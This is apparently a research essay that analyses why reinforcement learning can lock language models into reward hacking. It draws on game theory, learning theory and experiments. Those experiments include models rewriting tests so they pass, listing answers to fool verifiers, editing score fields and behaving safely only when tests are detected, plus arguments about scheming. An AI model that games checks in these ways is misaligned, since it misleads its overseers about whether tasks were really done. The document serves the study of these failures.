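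Suppose the mutation rate ε is 0.1 in one period in ten and zero in the rest, so it still averages 0.01. The chance that five particular hunters mutate together, as leaving stag requires, rises from 1 in 10¹⁰ to 1 in 10⁶. For the 15 needed to leave hare, it rises from 1 in 10³⁰ to 1 in 10¹⁶. Leaving hare is still rarer, but its probability has grown by a factor of 10¹⁴, compared with 10⁴ for leaving stag.

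### When the mutation rate depends on the state

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, asked what happens if mutation rates vary from state to state. If mutations represent experiments, people surely experiment less when they are already earning a lot or have long experience.

If hare hunters in the running example mutate with probability ε and stag hunters, who earn more, mutate with the smaller probability ε^α, the probability of leaving hare is of order ε¹⁵ and the probability of leaving stag is of order ε^(5α). When α is above 3, stag is harder to leave than hare, and the long-run prediction changes from hare to stag. In Bergin and Lipman's terms, the smaller basin of attraction can be the deeper one. With ε = 0.01, the two equilibria are about equally hard to leave when stag hunters mutate once in a million periods. In Bergin and Lipman's example, the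 threshold p* is 0.6, and in a large population the prediction changes when α is above 1.5.

Their theorem is much more general. Under mild conditions, for any outcome that can persist without mutations, some set of arbitrarily small mutation rates makes the population spend almost all its time there. The same holds for any mixture of such outcomes, with the population dividing its time in almost exactly those proportions. Without a reason to restrict the rates, the theory therefore doesn't predict which equilibrium is selected, and risk dominance has no special role.

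The two mutation rates have to shrink at different speeds for this to work. If stag hunters always mutate a hundred times less often than hare hunters, the limit as ε goes to zero is unchanged. But that limit may be a poor guide to a process in which ε is not tiny. At ε = 0.01, a fixed ratio of more than 10,000 between the two rates is enough to make stag harder to leave than hare.

van Damme and Weibull (2002), in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, replied with a model in which players can avoid mistakes at some cost. According to *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005), this makes mutations rarer at the risk-dominant equilibrium, so the original prediction returns. It also argues that the cost of control is not what drives the result. What matters is that players take more care when a mistake would lose them more. In the running example, mistakes are therefore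 rarer at hare, where a lone switch costs more.

Policy-gradient training has no rule of that kind. How often a policy tries an alternative depends on how much reward it would lose by doing so, but also on how often it tried the alternative at the start and how long training has reinforced something else. This is closer to a case that Bergin and Lipman attribute to Lawrence Blume, in which the mutation rate in a state falls quickly as the process revisits that state. The states that the process visits early can then become very hard to leave, and several long-run outcomes are possible.

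### Shocks that hit everyone at once

Fudenberg and Harris (1992), in *Evolutionary dynamics with aggregate shocks*, put the randomness into the payoffs. Hofbauer and Imhof write their equation for the number of players Z who use a strategy as

dZ = Z(u dt + σ dW),

where u is the strategy's average payoff, dW is a random shock over a short interval and σ is the size of the shocks. Every stag hunter gets the same shock, as in a week of bad weather, so it doesn't average out however large the population is.

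The process is guaranteed to settle into a long-run pattern independent of its starting point only if there is mutation. As the mutation rate and the shocks shrink to zero, the population spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium. However, a review of *Evolutionary dynamics with aggregate shocks* notes that this result does not hold if the underlying dynamics change. Cabrales adds that agreement with the mutation-counting model is specific to two-by-two games. In his many-player example, counting mutations selects the worse equilibrium, while shared shocks select the better one.

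Minibatch noise, the randomness from updating on a small sample of prompts and outputs, is closer to these shocks than to mutation, because an unlucky batch moves the whole policy at once and can't bring back a strategy that has disappeared. If 80 per cent of graders are faithful and rewards are as in the grader table, honest work earns more on average. But in about 8 per cent of batches of 16 prompts, enough graders are unfaithful that the exploit earns more.

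With 256 prompts per batch, this almost never happens. That weakens the comparison with Fudenberg and Harris, because a larger population doesn't reduce the shocks in their model. A bug that corrupts every grader for a day is a better match, since larger batches wouldn't reduce its effect. Even then, their theorem is about selection between stable outcomes, so it doesn't help if the rewards give training only one, as they do when a fixed grader gives one strategy a higher average reward.

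### The hot stove effect

A learner can come to prefer a sure reward even without an opponent. It repeats what has worked, so it tries an option less often if that option looks worse than it is, and the mistaken impression lasts. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold ones too. The effect biases learners against risky and unfamiliar options even when they have no dislike of risk.

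Suppose an exploit always earns 0.5, which the learner knows, while an honest attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The learner makes honest attempts as long as their average reward so far is at least 0.5, and otherwise uses the exploit. It therefore gives up on honest attempts the first time failures outnumber successes. If attempts succeed with probability s > 1/2, the chance that this ever happens is (1 − s)/s, by a standard result for random walks.

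| Success rate of honest attempts | Average reward for honest work | Chance of ending at the exploit for good |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 67% |
| 70% | 0.7 | 43% |
| 80% | 0.8 | 25% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 11% |

The error goes only one way. If honest attempts succeed 40 per cent of the time, a lucky streak may make the learner overestimate that rate for a while, but it keeps trying and eventually corrects its estimate. Risk dominance can't explain the preference, because p* is exactly one half here and both options earn 0.5 at even odds.

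According to Denrell and March, slower or less precise learning reduces the bias but also makes a learner more likely to persist with options that really are bad. Denrell shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias arises even if the learner only samples an option less when it looks inferior, without avoiding it completely.

Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, found a bias toward sure rewards in ε-greedy, a common algorithm that usually picks the option with the best average reward so far and occasionally picks at random. In one case, the algorithm chooses between an option that always gives a reward of 0 and one that gives 1 or −1 with equal probability, so both have the same expected reward. If random picks become rarer at a suitable rate, the probability of choosing the sure option approaches 1.

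The proof tracks the running total from the risky lever. While the total is positive, the algorithm keeps pulling that lever, so the total changes at almost every step. Once the total is negative, it changes only when the algorithm occasionally picks the lever at random, so it is negative most of the time.

When the risky option is better on average, ε-greedy eventually finds it. But in simulations where the risky payoff was spread evenly between −1 and 1.2, with an average of 0.1, it preferred a guaranteed payoff of 0 for a long time.

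Haupt and Narayanan offer two corrections. The first divides each reward by the square root of the probability of picking that option, which gives more weight to rewards from options the algorithm was unlikely to pick. Dividing by the probability itself, the usual way to remove such a bias, overcorrected and made the algorithm prefer risk. The second correction adds a bonus to the estimate of any option with few trials.

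Ordinary policy-gradient methods keep no running average of reward for each option, and GRPO computes a new group mean for every update. Past luck still affects the policy's probabilities, because an unlucky honest attempt makes another honest attempt less likely. Whether this can leave the policy stuck on the exploit depends on how quickly its probabilities concentrate on one option.

### Committing too early

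In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied early commitment in natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps when it samples an unlikely option. The three options had the same rewards as in the earlier softmax example (1, 0.7 and 0), and the policy initially chose them with probabilities of about 0.6, 12 and 88 per cent. Following the exact gradient leads to the best option, but with sampled gradients, some of the 15 runs settled on the option worth 0.7.

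The outcome depended on the baseline, the number that the method subtracts from each reward before updating. Some runs headed for a worse option even with the baseline that minimises the variance of the updates. Every run headed for the best option when the researchers raised that baseline by 0.5 or used the policy's average reward instead. Raising or lowering the variance-minimising baseline by the same amount makes the updates equally noisy, so noise alone doesn't explain the difference. A low baseline leaves most rewards positive after the subtraction, so the update usually reinforces whatever the policy has just done.

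A policy can get stuck in an even simpler case, where one option gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. If the baseline is −1, even the worse option appears to do better than expected by 1. Suppose the policy starts at even odds with a step size of 0.5. If it picks the worse option first, the probability of picking the better one falls to 27 per cent. A second bad pick reduces this to 16 per cent and a third to 9 per cent. Multiplying the chances of a bad pick at every step gives a probability of about 24 per cent that the policy never picks the better option. Chung and colleagues ran a similar test 100 times at each of three step sizes, and 5, 14 and 22 per cent of runs ended at the worse option, from the smallest step size to the largest.

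Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 solves this two-option problem, because sampling either option then pushes the policy towards the good one. GRPO's group mean always lies between the highest and lowest rewards in the group, which avoids the worst of the problem. But the group mean doesn't help an option that is missing from the group, and when honest work makes up 2 per cent of samples, most groups of 16 contain none.

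The same pattern appeared in a task with many steps. An agent started in one corner room of a four-room grid, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the adjacent rooms and one worth 1 in the farthest room. Policies trained with lower baselines became predictable sooner and tended to get stuck at lower rewards. With the lowest baseline, the agent reached no goal within the time limit.

Plain policy gradient is safer in theory. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that with a softmax policy and a separate score for each option, sampled updates lead to the best option with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, if no two options have the same average reward. The reason is how fast the policy commits to an option. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures this with the committal rate, which is how quickly the probability of all other options would shrink if the policy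 sampled the same option forever.

Under plain policy gradient, the other option's probability shrinks no faster than 1/t after t steps. At that rate, the policy would still try something else an average of about 2.3 times between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and about as often in every later tenfold increase in steps, so it never stops exploring for good. In the example with even odds, natural policy gradient cuts the other option's probability by roughly 40 per cent at each step. After 20 bad picks in a row, the chance that the policy ever tries the good option is about 1 in 20,000.

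The guarantee for plain policy gradient includes no useful bound on how long convergence takes, and the softmax plateau can last longer than a real training run. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the guarantee to options that share features, which is slightly closer to a real network, but only under extra assumptions about the rewards and features.

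Chung and colleagues' most direct remedy resembles mutation. They sample from a second policy that gives every option some minimum probability, and reweight the updates to correct for this. The minimum may decline over time, but more slowly than 1/√t. The remedy is hard to copy with a language model. Giving every possible text a minimum probability would fill training with gibberish, and setting a minimum for every strategy would require the developer to know the strategies in advance.

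### Where training starts

The starting point may matter more than anything else in a finite training run with shrinking exploration, whereas under constant mutation it stops mattering in the long run.

When two strategies earn the same reward, an early lead tends to grow, which Geodesic calls "rich-get-richer". When Geodesic made two such strategies equally likely at the start and used sampled updates, runs ended with different policies depending on what the policy sampled in the first few steps. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduced the spread between runs.

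Luck also mattered in Geodesic's model of a choice between faithful work and a more rewarding hack. From some starting points, a policy trained with the exact gradient was still doing faithful work when the run ended, but in a few runs trained on samples, the policy found the hack early and kept it. A starting point that looks safe on average can therefore still lead to the hack in a single run.

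Geodesic applied the same equations to motives. One motive produces good behavior everywhere, and another produces the same behavior during training but bad behavior elsewhere. Three runs that began with different proportions of the two had indistinguishable training records. Only the run that began with more of the good motive led to good behavior outside training.

Text about reward hacking can shift the starting point. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues continued the pretraining of several Anthropic models on one of two sets of synthetic documents, one describing Claude as prone to reward hacking and the other saying it never does this. Neither set contained demonstrations. They then gave the models tasks meant to elicit hacking, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications.

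| Model | Hacking rate before | After documents saying Claude hacks | After documents saying it never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The pattern didn't hold in every model. The first set didn't increase hacking in model L, and the second didn't reduce it in the small model S, which struggled to stay on task anyway. In the XL model, reasoning about reward rose after either set, from 0.5 per cent to 7.3 per cent with the first and to 2.2 per cent with the second. Some documents in the second set described following the user's intent as the best way to maximise reward, which may explain the smaller rise.

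The rates of rarer, more blatant hacks also changed. After brief training that rewarded only the format of answers, the ordinary Haiku model tried to overwrite a Python test function in 0.02 per cent of cases. The version trained on documents saying that Claude hacks tried in 0.09 per cent. If reinforcement learning began at those rates, about one in 310 groups of 16 would contain such an attempt for the first model, and one in 70 for the second. The documents would not have changed any reward, but the second model would probably find the exploit sooner in training.

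More realistic post-training removed most of the effect. Test overwriting fell to zero or to a level statistically indistinguishable from it, and the remaining differences in hacking were small. Hu and colleagues also trained some models to be helpful, which left very little reward-seeking, and then put them in a toy environment that encouraged hacking. All of them learned to hack more, but those trained earlier on text saying that Claude hacks ended up with much more reward-seeking. An initial tendency can therefore seem to disappear and still affect what later training produces. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary, and they used far more text on the subject than a model would normally be trained on, roughly 90 to 150 million tokens per set.

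### Bonuses and penalties

An entropy bonus comes closest to restoring mutation. It acts like an extra reward of −T ln p for an option with probability p, where T sets the size of the bonus, so rare options gain the most. Suppose T is 0.1 and a policy exploits 99 per cent of the time for a reward of 0.7 and works honestly the rest of the time for a reward of 1. The bonus raises the value of honest work to about 1.46, and its lead over the exploit grows from 0.3 to about 0.76. If the policy worked honestly only 0.01 per cent of the time, honest work would be worth about 1.92.

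The bonus works only on outputs the policy samples, so it can't help with a strategy that never appears. In language models it usually applies to individual tokens, and a policy can collect it by varying its wording while using the same exploit. Where the bonus works, the final frequency of a mistake depends on how much reward the mistake loses, as in van Damme and Weibull's model.

A penalty for moving away from the initial model preserves only the variety that the model already had. The starting point therefore has a permanent influence on the result, which constant mutation would eventually erase. In the softmax example, a penalty weight of 0.1 leads to about 67 per cent honest work. If the initial policy had exploited twice as often, with correspondingly fewer failures, the figure would be 50 per cent.

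## Do exploits win because they fill more of the parameter space?

The basins discussed so far are sets of starting points, but neural network researchers also use "basin" for a region of parameter space where the network's behaviour is roughly the same. An exploit may fill a much larger region than honest work if it depends on fewer parameters having particular values. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory predicts when a larger region wins even though the behaviour there is worse.

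### Measuring a region

The theory starts with how much a solution's parameters can change before its loss, a measure of error, rises noticeably. Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is x² + y², both parameters must be near zero for the loss to be low. If the loss is x², only x must be near zero, and y can have any value. The area in which the loss stays below a small number ε is πε in the first case and 4√ε in the second. When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the first area shrinks a hundredfold and the second only tenfold.

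More generally, the volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ. The exponent λ, called the local learning coefficient, is 1 for the first loss and 1/2 for the second. When a solution has a lower λ, more changes to its parameters leave the loss almost unchanged, and the solution counts as simpler in the theory.

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all parameter settings and then shifts it towards those that fit the data. After n data points, the learner has multiplied the probability of a setting with average loss L by e^(−nL). Within a region, only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the region's best still count, and they have a volume of about n^(−λ). The region's weight is therefore about e^(−nL) n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this is

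nL + λ log n,

and the region with the lower total has more weight.

### More data can reverse the result

Suppose an exploit has a loss of 0.02 and a λ of 5, while an honest solution has a loss of 0 and a λ of 30.

| Data points (n) | Total for the exploit | Total for the honest solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54.5 | 207.2 |
| 10,000 | 246.1 | 276.3 |
| 11,700 | 280.8 | 281.0 |
| 20,000 | 449.5 | 297.1 |
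| 100,000 | 2,057.6 | 345.4 |

The totals are equal when n/log n is 25/0.02 = 1,250, so n is about 11,700. The switch is abrupt because the weights depend exponentially on the totals. At 11,000 data points, the exploit's region has about 300,000 times the weight of the honest one, but by 12,500 the honest region has over a million times the weight of the exploit's.

As with risk dominance, a broad but worse solution can beat a narrow, better one. But the parameter-space explanation involves no other player, and more data eventually favours the better solution, whereas a longer run of the mutation-counting model only gives the population more time to reach hare. The size of the better solution's advantage also matters. If the exploit's loss were 0.04, the honest solution would overtake it at about 5,400 data points. The hunters' threshold, by contrast, can stay the same however large the payoff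 from mutual stag hunting is.

More data doesn't help if the two solutions have the same loss, as when an exploit and honest work both pass every test. The simpler solution has more weight at every n, and with these values of λ, each tenfold increase in data multiplies its advantage in weight by 10²⁵. Adding tests that the exploit fails would give it a higher loss than honest work, and more data could then increase the effect of that difference.

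### A mouse that heads for the corner

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to reinforcement learning. They replaced loss with regret, the highest average reward that any policy in the model can earn minus the average reward of the current one. The number of data points becomes the number of attempts the learner has seen, and the crossover comes when

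n/log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in regret).

They tested the idea on a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. The mouse gets a larger reward for reaching the cheese in fewer steps. In the main experiments, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. They trained a convolutional network with a basic policy gradient method. The grid has only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so they could calculate the regret exactly.

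Training moved through three stages, with long plateaus and fairly sudden transitions. At each transition, regret fell and the estimated λ rose. The table gives averages over 25 runs.

| Stage | What the mouse does | Average λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 |
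| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 328.7 |

The second stage meets the conjecture's condition, because going to the cheese earns more than going to the corner, yet training stays at the corner policy for a long time. In one run, stopping at step 2,000 would have produced a mouse that goes to the corner. Earlier work had found that if the cheese is always in the corner during training, the mouse still goes to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. In that case the two policies earn the same reward in training, so the theory favours the simpler one however long training lasts.

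The plateaus alone are weak evidence for the theory, because a softmax policy with three options also stays at a worse option for a while before switching, without any difference in volume. The rise in λ is more specific to the theory, but we would also expect it if better policies simply needed more precise parameters. Elliott and colleagues chose the settings that most often produced two transitions. With some other settings, the mouse skipped the corner stage and went directly from the first stage to the third.

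### Twenty starting positions

*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) uses susceptibilities to study the internals of the same kind of agent. A susceptibility measures how the complexity of one part of the network changes when a particular starting position becomes slightly more common.

In the first stage, the mouse ignored the cheese, but the susceptibilities already distinguished some positions from others. In about 20 positions that stood out unexpectedly, the cheese was next to the top-left corner and the mouse was on the left or top edge, so it could not reach the cheese by moving only up and left. When the researchers removed these positions from training, the share of runs that reached the third stage fell from 91.4 to 67.0 per cent. Removing the matching positions at the opposite corner lowered it only to 89.0 per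 cent.

The removed positions made up fewer than one in a thousand training episodes, so leaving them out hardly changes the difference in average regret between the corner policy and the cheese policy. The crossover formula doesn't explain such a large effect unless removing them changed λ a great deal. These positions seem to matter for how training moves from one policy to the other, which a comparison of the two regions leaves out.

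Another result fits the theory better. Once the mouse was going straight to the cheese, its policy barely changed, but λ kept falling. Among settings with equal regret, the theory favours those with lower λ, and training moved in that direction. But another measure of the network's structure did not show the same simplification. At the start of the third stage, the network was harder to steer away from the cheese in some directions than in others, and this difference did not shrink.

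### When two goals earn the same reward

When two goals earn the same reward, the reward also doesn't determine which one an agent will pursue in new situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Following either the colour or the shape would have earned the full reward.

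Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each and 96 on two objects in succession. They then recorded which object each agent reached first in mazes containing two, using 276 different pairs. Agents generally followed shape more than colour. Crosses attracted them most and black attracted them least, probably because the maze walls were also black. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the type of network and describe it in terms of how fast the network learns each feature. They did not measure parameter volume, so a difference in learning speed could explain the result without any difference in volume.

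An agent's early training also affected what it valued later. In Brown and Young's model, each feature has a value, and training on an object raises the values of its features until they add up to a target. Suppose the target is 2 and the agent learns all features equally fast. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. If the next object is a red cross, red already supplies half the target, so red and cross each gain half of the remaining 1. The final values are 1.5 for red, 1 for diamond and 0.5 for cross.

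Training on the red cross alone would have given cross a value of 1. The earlier goal therefore persists, the shared feature gets stronger, and the new feature gets less value than it otherwise would. Reversing the order would leave cross at 1 and diamond at 0.5. If the two objects share no features, the order makes no difference in this example. The real agents showed the same pattern.

Brown and Young also fitted their model to a larger set of 298 agents, some of which saw distracting objects in training. The model's prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.153 for a version that ignored the order of training and 0.204 for a version that used only the last stage. So what an agent had trained on mattered much more than the order.

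A Bayesian learner would reach the same result from the same data in any order, so the small overall effect of order roughly fits the volume account. The clear effect when goals share a feature is harder to explain by volume. Brown and Young trained only one agent on each sequence, so chance may explain some of the differences between agents.

### What should be counted?

The claim that training favours larger regions resembles a disputed argument about scheming, which is when an AI system behaves well during training to serve an ulterior goal. According to the argument, many goals could motivate a schemer, while a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward. Since there are more possible schemers, training should be more likely to produce one.

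Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, even though almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong.

Training can also reach bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to do well on their training data but no better than chance on new data. These networks were often close to the ones that ordinary training finds. Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of possible outcomes is weak evidence of which one training will produce.

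One reply in the discussion of their essay is that the parody counts functions, while training selects parameter settings. Many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, so counting settings predicts that networks will generalise. This is close to the reasoning of singular learning theory. But the reply doesn't show that the simplest goal is the one the designer wanted.

The same discussion describes a game-playing agent that learned to run right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed this. Running right then earned less than collecting the coin. Many stranger rules would also have fitted the new episodes, but the agent learned the intended one.

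Belrose and Pope also object to the word "simple". If "simple" just means "likely to be found by training", calling an exploit simple doesn't explain why training found it. The coefficient λ avoids this circularity, because researchers can estimate it from the shape of the loss around a solution without knowing how often training ends there.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) reopened the dispute with Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if you choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random distance along a radius, and 1/4 if you choose the midpoint at random. Similarly, the proportion of dangerous AI systems depends on whether you count goals, programs or parameter settings.

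One commenter answered that almost any reasonable way of counting would make friendly systems rare. The post's author replied by analogy that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks it provides less when the way of counting is further from how training works.

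Bertrand's paradox is less of a problem for singular learning theory, because the theory specifies what to count and the initial probabilities matter little when there is plenty of data. In the worked example, making the exploit's region 22,000 times as likely at the start would only move the crossover from about 11,700 data points to about 12,300.

### From volumes to real exploits

The larger problem is that policy gradient training isn't Bayesian sampling. A Bayesian learner weighs every region of parameter space at once, while gradient training moves through the space from one starting point and may never reach the region with the most weight. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that how gradient training relates to Bayesian learning is still an open question.

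Their own agents illustrate the difference. When the cheese was equally likely to be anywhere, so that the task favoured no direction, 79 per cent of 101 trained networks still handled one or two directions differently from the rest. Which directions these were depended mostly on the network's initial parameters. A language model starts reinforcement learning from pretrained parameters, so a large region of parameter space far from them may have no influence on the run.

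The proof also requires that no attempt earn more than the best policy reliably earns from the same start. Many tasks don't meet this condition, including most that involve luck, where even the best policy gets the top reward only some of the time.

It is also hard to tell whether a real exploit has a lower λ than honest work. λ describes the network that writes the program, so the exploit doesn't necessarily have a lower λ just because a three-entry lookup table is shorter than a program that finds primes. To use the trick on every task, the network must find the tests and copy their answers correctly. It may also have learned to write honest programs during pretraining, in which case honest work would require little further change.

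Estimating λ means calculating the regret for many slightly altered copies of the network. For a language model, each calculation would require generating and grading new outputs. Even in the gridworld, the estimates for the third stage averaged 329 with a standard deviation of 85, although every mouse in that stage went straight to the cheese.

The theory may apply more directly to reward models, which learn from a fixed set of human comparisons. These datasets are small compared with those used in pretraining, and training is most likely to settle on a simple, less accurate solution when the dataset is small. A reward model might therefore learn that longer answers are better, because that rule is simpler than a full account of quality and fits the comparisons nearly as well. A policy trained on that reward model would get more reward by padding its answers than by improving them. The volume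 argument would then explain the reward model's flaw, and the policy would learn to exploit it through ordinary optimisation.

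## What do experiments on language models show?

Risk dominance, slow convergence, a lack of honest samples or a higher reward for the exploit could all lead a policy to the same final behaviour, so that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Experiments can separate these explanations if researchers vary the rewards or the starting policy, and if they know how much reward honest work would have received.

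### Where the predictions differ

The main alternative to the stag-hunt account is ordinary optimisation, in which training moves towards whatever earns the highest average proxy reward. The stag-hunt account predicts that training can end at an exploit even when honest work would earn more proxy reward, whereas ordinary optimisation allows this only if the run stops too early.

The accounts also predict different outcomes for runs that share a reward but start from different policies. A stag hunt has two basins of attraction, so some runs should end at the exploit and others at honest work. Under ordinary optimisation, all runs should approach the same behaviour, though perhaps at very different speeds. A lasting difference between end points would not establish that training is a stag hunt, because ties and skills that grow with practice can also create two basins.

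A stag hunt also predicts that an exploit can persist after a partial repair to the grader. Suppose the repair cuts the exploit's reward from 1 to 0.5, while honest work earns 1 when everything it depends on goes right and 0.1 otherwise. A policy in the exploit's basin would keep exploiting. If the repair cut the exploit's reward to 0, the exploit would not be stable under either account. A fair test needs a policy that already exploits but still produces some honest work. Otherwise, the exploit could persist simply for lack of honest samples.

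Both accounts predict more exploits on harder tasks, so finding this pattern does not support one over the other. Suppose an exploit always earns 0.7, while an honest attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. When a task is hard enough that honest attempts succeed less than 70 per cent of the time, the exploit earns more on average, so ordinary optimisation favours it. In a stag hunt, a hunter gives up on the stag for the same reason when the partner becomes less reliable.

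The pattern is common. In *Kevin* (2025), an early seven-billion-parameter model trained to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, often just copied the reference implementation. When a model can't write a working kernel, the copies are probably the only outputs that receive any reward, and scaling the rewards within each group then reinforces them strongly. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* similarly suggests that current models misbehave more on ambitious or impossible tasks because they may be unable to succeed without cheating or lying.

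### Exploits that earn at least as much

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) trained models in four "vulnerability games", each with a different loophole. Models learned to behave safely only in situations that looked like tests, to copy text that raised an automatic score, to change a score field they could reach, and to claim too often that their answers were correct. These strategies increased the reward, and ordinary task performance sometimes stayed the same or improved. An exploit that adds reward on top of honest work earns more than honest work alone, so ordinary optimisation explains why it spreads.

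*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on puzzles about trains. The model is given descriptions of several trains and told which are eastbound. It then has to write a logical rule that explains the difference, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models instead list the eastbound trains by name, which satisfies a grader that checks only whether each train gets the right label. Others disguise the list as a rule by naming particular cars.

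To catch both tricks, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars and checked the same answer again, because a real rule still works after the renaming but a list doesn't. The table gives results for the hardest of four levels, which had 250 puzzles.

| Model | Solved with a real rule | Passed only with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% |
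| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% |

Together, the models used about 40 shortcuts in the easier half of the benchmark and about 460 in the harder half. But difficulty alone didn't lead every model to use them. The two OLMo models solved equally few of the hardest puzzles, and only the one with longer reinforcement learning used shortcuts. Models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without automatic checks, including GPT-4o, used none at any difficulty level.

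OpenAI hasn't published how it trained the GPT-5 models, so the researchers also ran a training experiment. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the grader that checks labels and the other with the grader that renames everything. In the first run, the two graders' scores were close until about step 250 and then diverged. By the end, the label-checking grader gave about 3.5 points more out of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

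A list of eastbound trains always satisfies the label-checking grader, while a rule satisfies it only if the rule is right. The exploit therefore earns the same reward as honest work on puzzles the model can solve, and more on the rest. The second run shows that the exploit doesn't appear when it earns no reward. But the model in that run had never learned the exploit, so the result is little evidence of whether a learned exploit would persist after the grader is fixed.

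### The same reward from different starts

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment in which researchers can measure proxy and true reward exactly. The model has to combine numbers such as 6, 83, 96 and 10 to reach a target such as 57. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes, so a model can earn it by solving the puzzle, rewriting the test so that it always passes, or changing the target to a number it can reach.

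When Khalifa and colleagues applied GRPO directly to eight small models, only two learned to exploit. They then fine-tuned the models on all 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that passed the returned test, about 1.2 per cent of which turned out to be hacks. The fine-tuned models still hacked at a rate near zero, but the rate soon rose under GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to hack before, ended up hacking in more than 96 per cent of cases, though one Llama model of similar size stayed near zero.

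For the Qwen model, the researchers also removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero, and by the end the model solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles. Fewer than 200 examples had greatly changed the outcome under the same reward.

This result resembles the second prediction of the stag-hunt account, except that the payoffs are reversed. The hacking policy earned a proxy reward of at least 0.96, compared with about 0.78 for the honest one. The honest policy settled for the lower reward, probably because it almost never tried the exploit. It might have found the exploit in a longer run.

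Another experiment varied the share of hacks in a fine-tuning set of 2,000 examples. With Llama-3.2-3B, the hacking rate reached about 80 per cent whether the share was 5, 10 or 20 per cent, though it took longer with a smaller share, as ordinary optimisation predicts. In two Qwen models of the same size, the rate levelled off at about 19 and 40 per cent when the share was 5 per cent, but reached 45 to 52 per cent with the larger shares. Either these models have more than one stable outcome or the runs were too short for the rates to converge.

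The fine-tuning data may also have determined which exploit each model settled on. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always rewrote the test, as in the examples it had seen, while a smaller model trained without those examples always changed the puzzle's target. Both exploits earn the full reward, so a model could settle on whichever one it used more often early in training. But the difference in model size could also explain the result.

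In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) taught a pretrained model about hacking strategies through synthetic documents or prompts, then trained it in some of the company's production environments. Learning to hack in these environments could lead to emergent misalignment, which is serious misbehaviour outside the training tasks.

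Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the study with open models and code in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 per cent of them. The environment allowed three exploits, including making the program exit before the tests run.

When the prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them, all four models learned to use them in most settings. When the models had only read about the exploits in about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to hack and both gpt-oss models did not, in two runs each. Combining the prompt with the documents led all four to hack. With problems this hard, an exploit that always passes earns far more than honest attempts, so the gpt-oss models again missed the higher reward because they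 didn't find the exploit. Golechha and colleagues had to encourage exploration even to get the Olmo models to hack after reading the documents.

One Olmo run learned to hack and later stopped, so the exploit was not permanent in that case. Hacking can also be hard to detect from a model's reasoning. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the initial model, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model more often hacked while reasoning as if it were solving the problem.

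### Tasks with no honest solution

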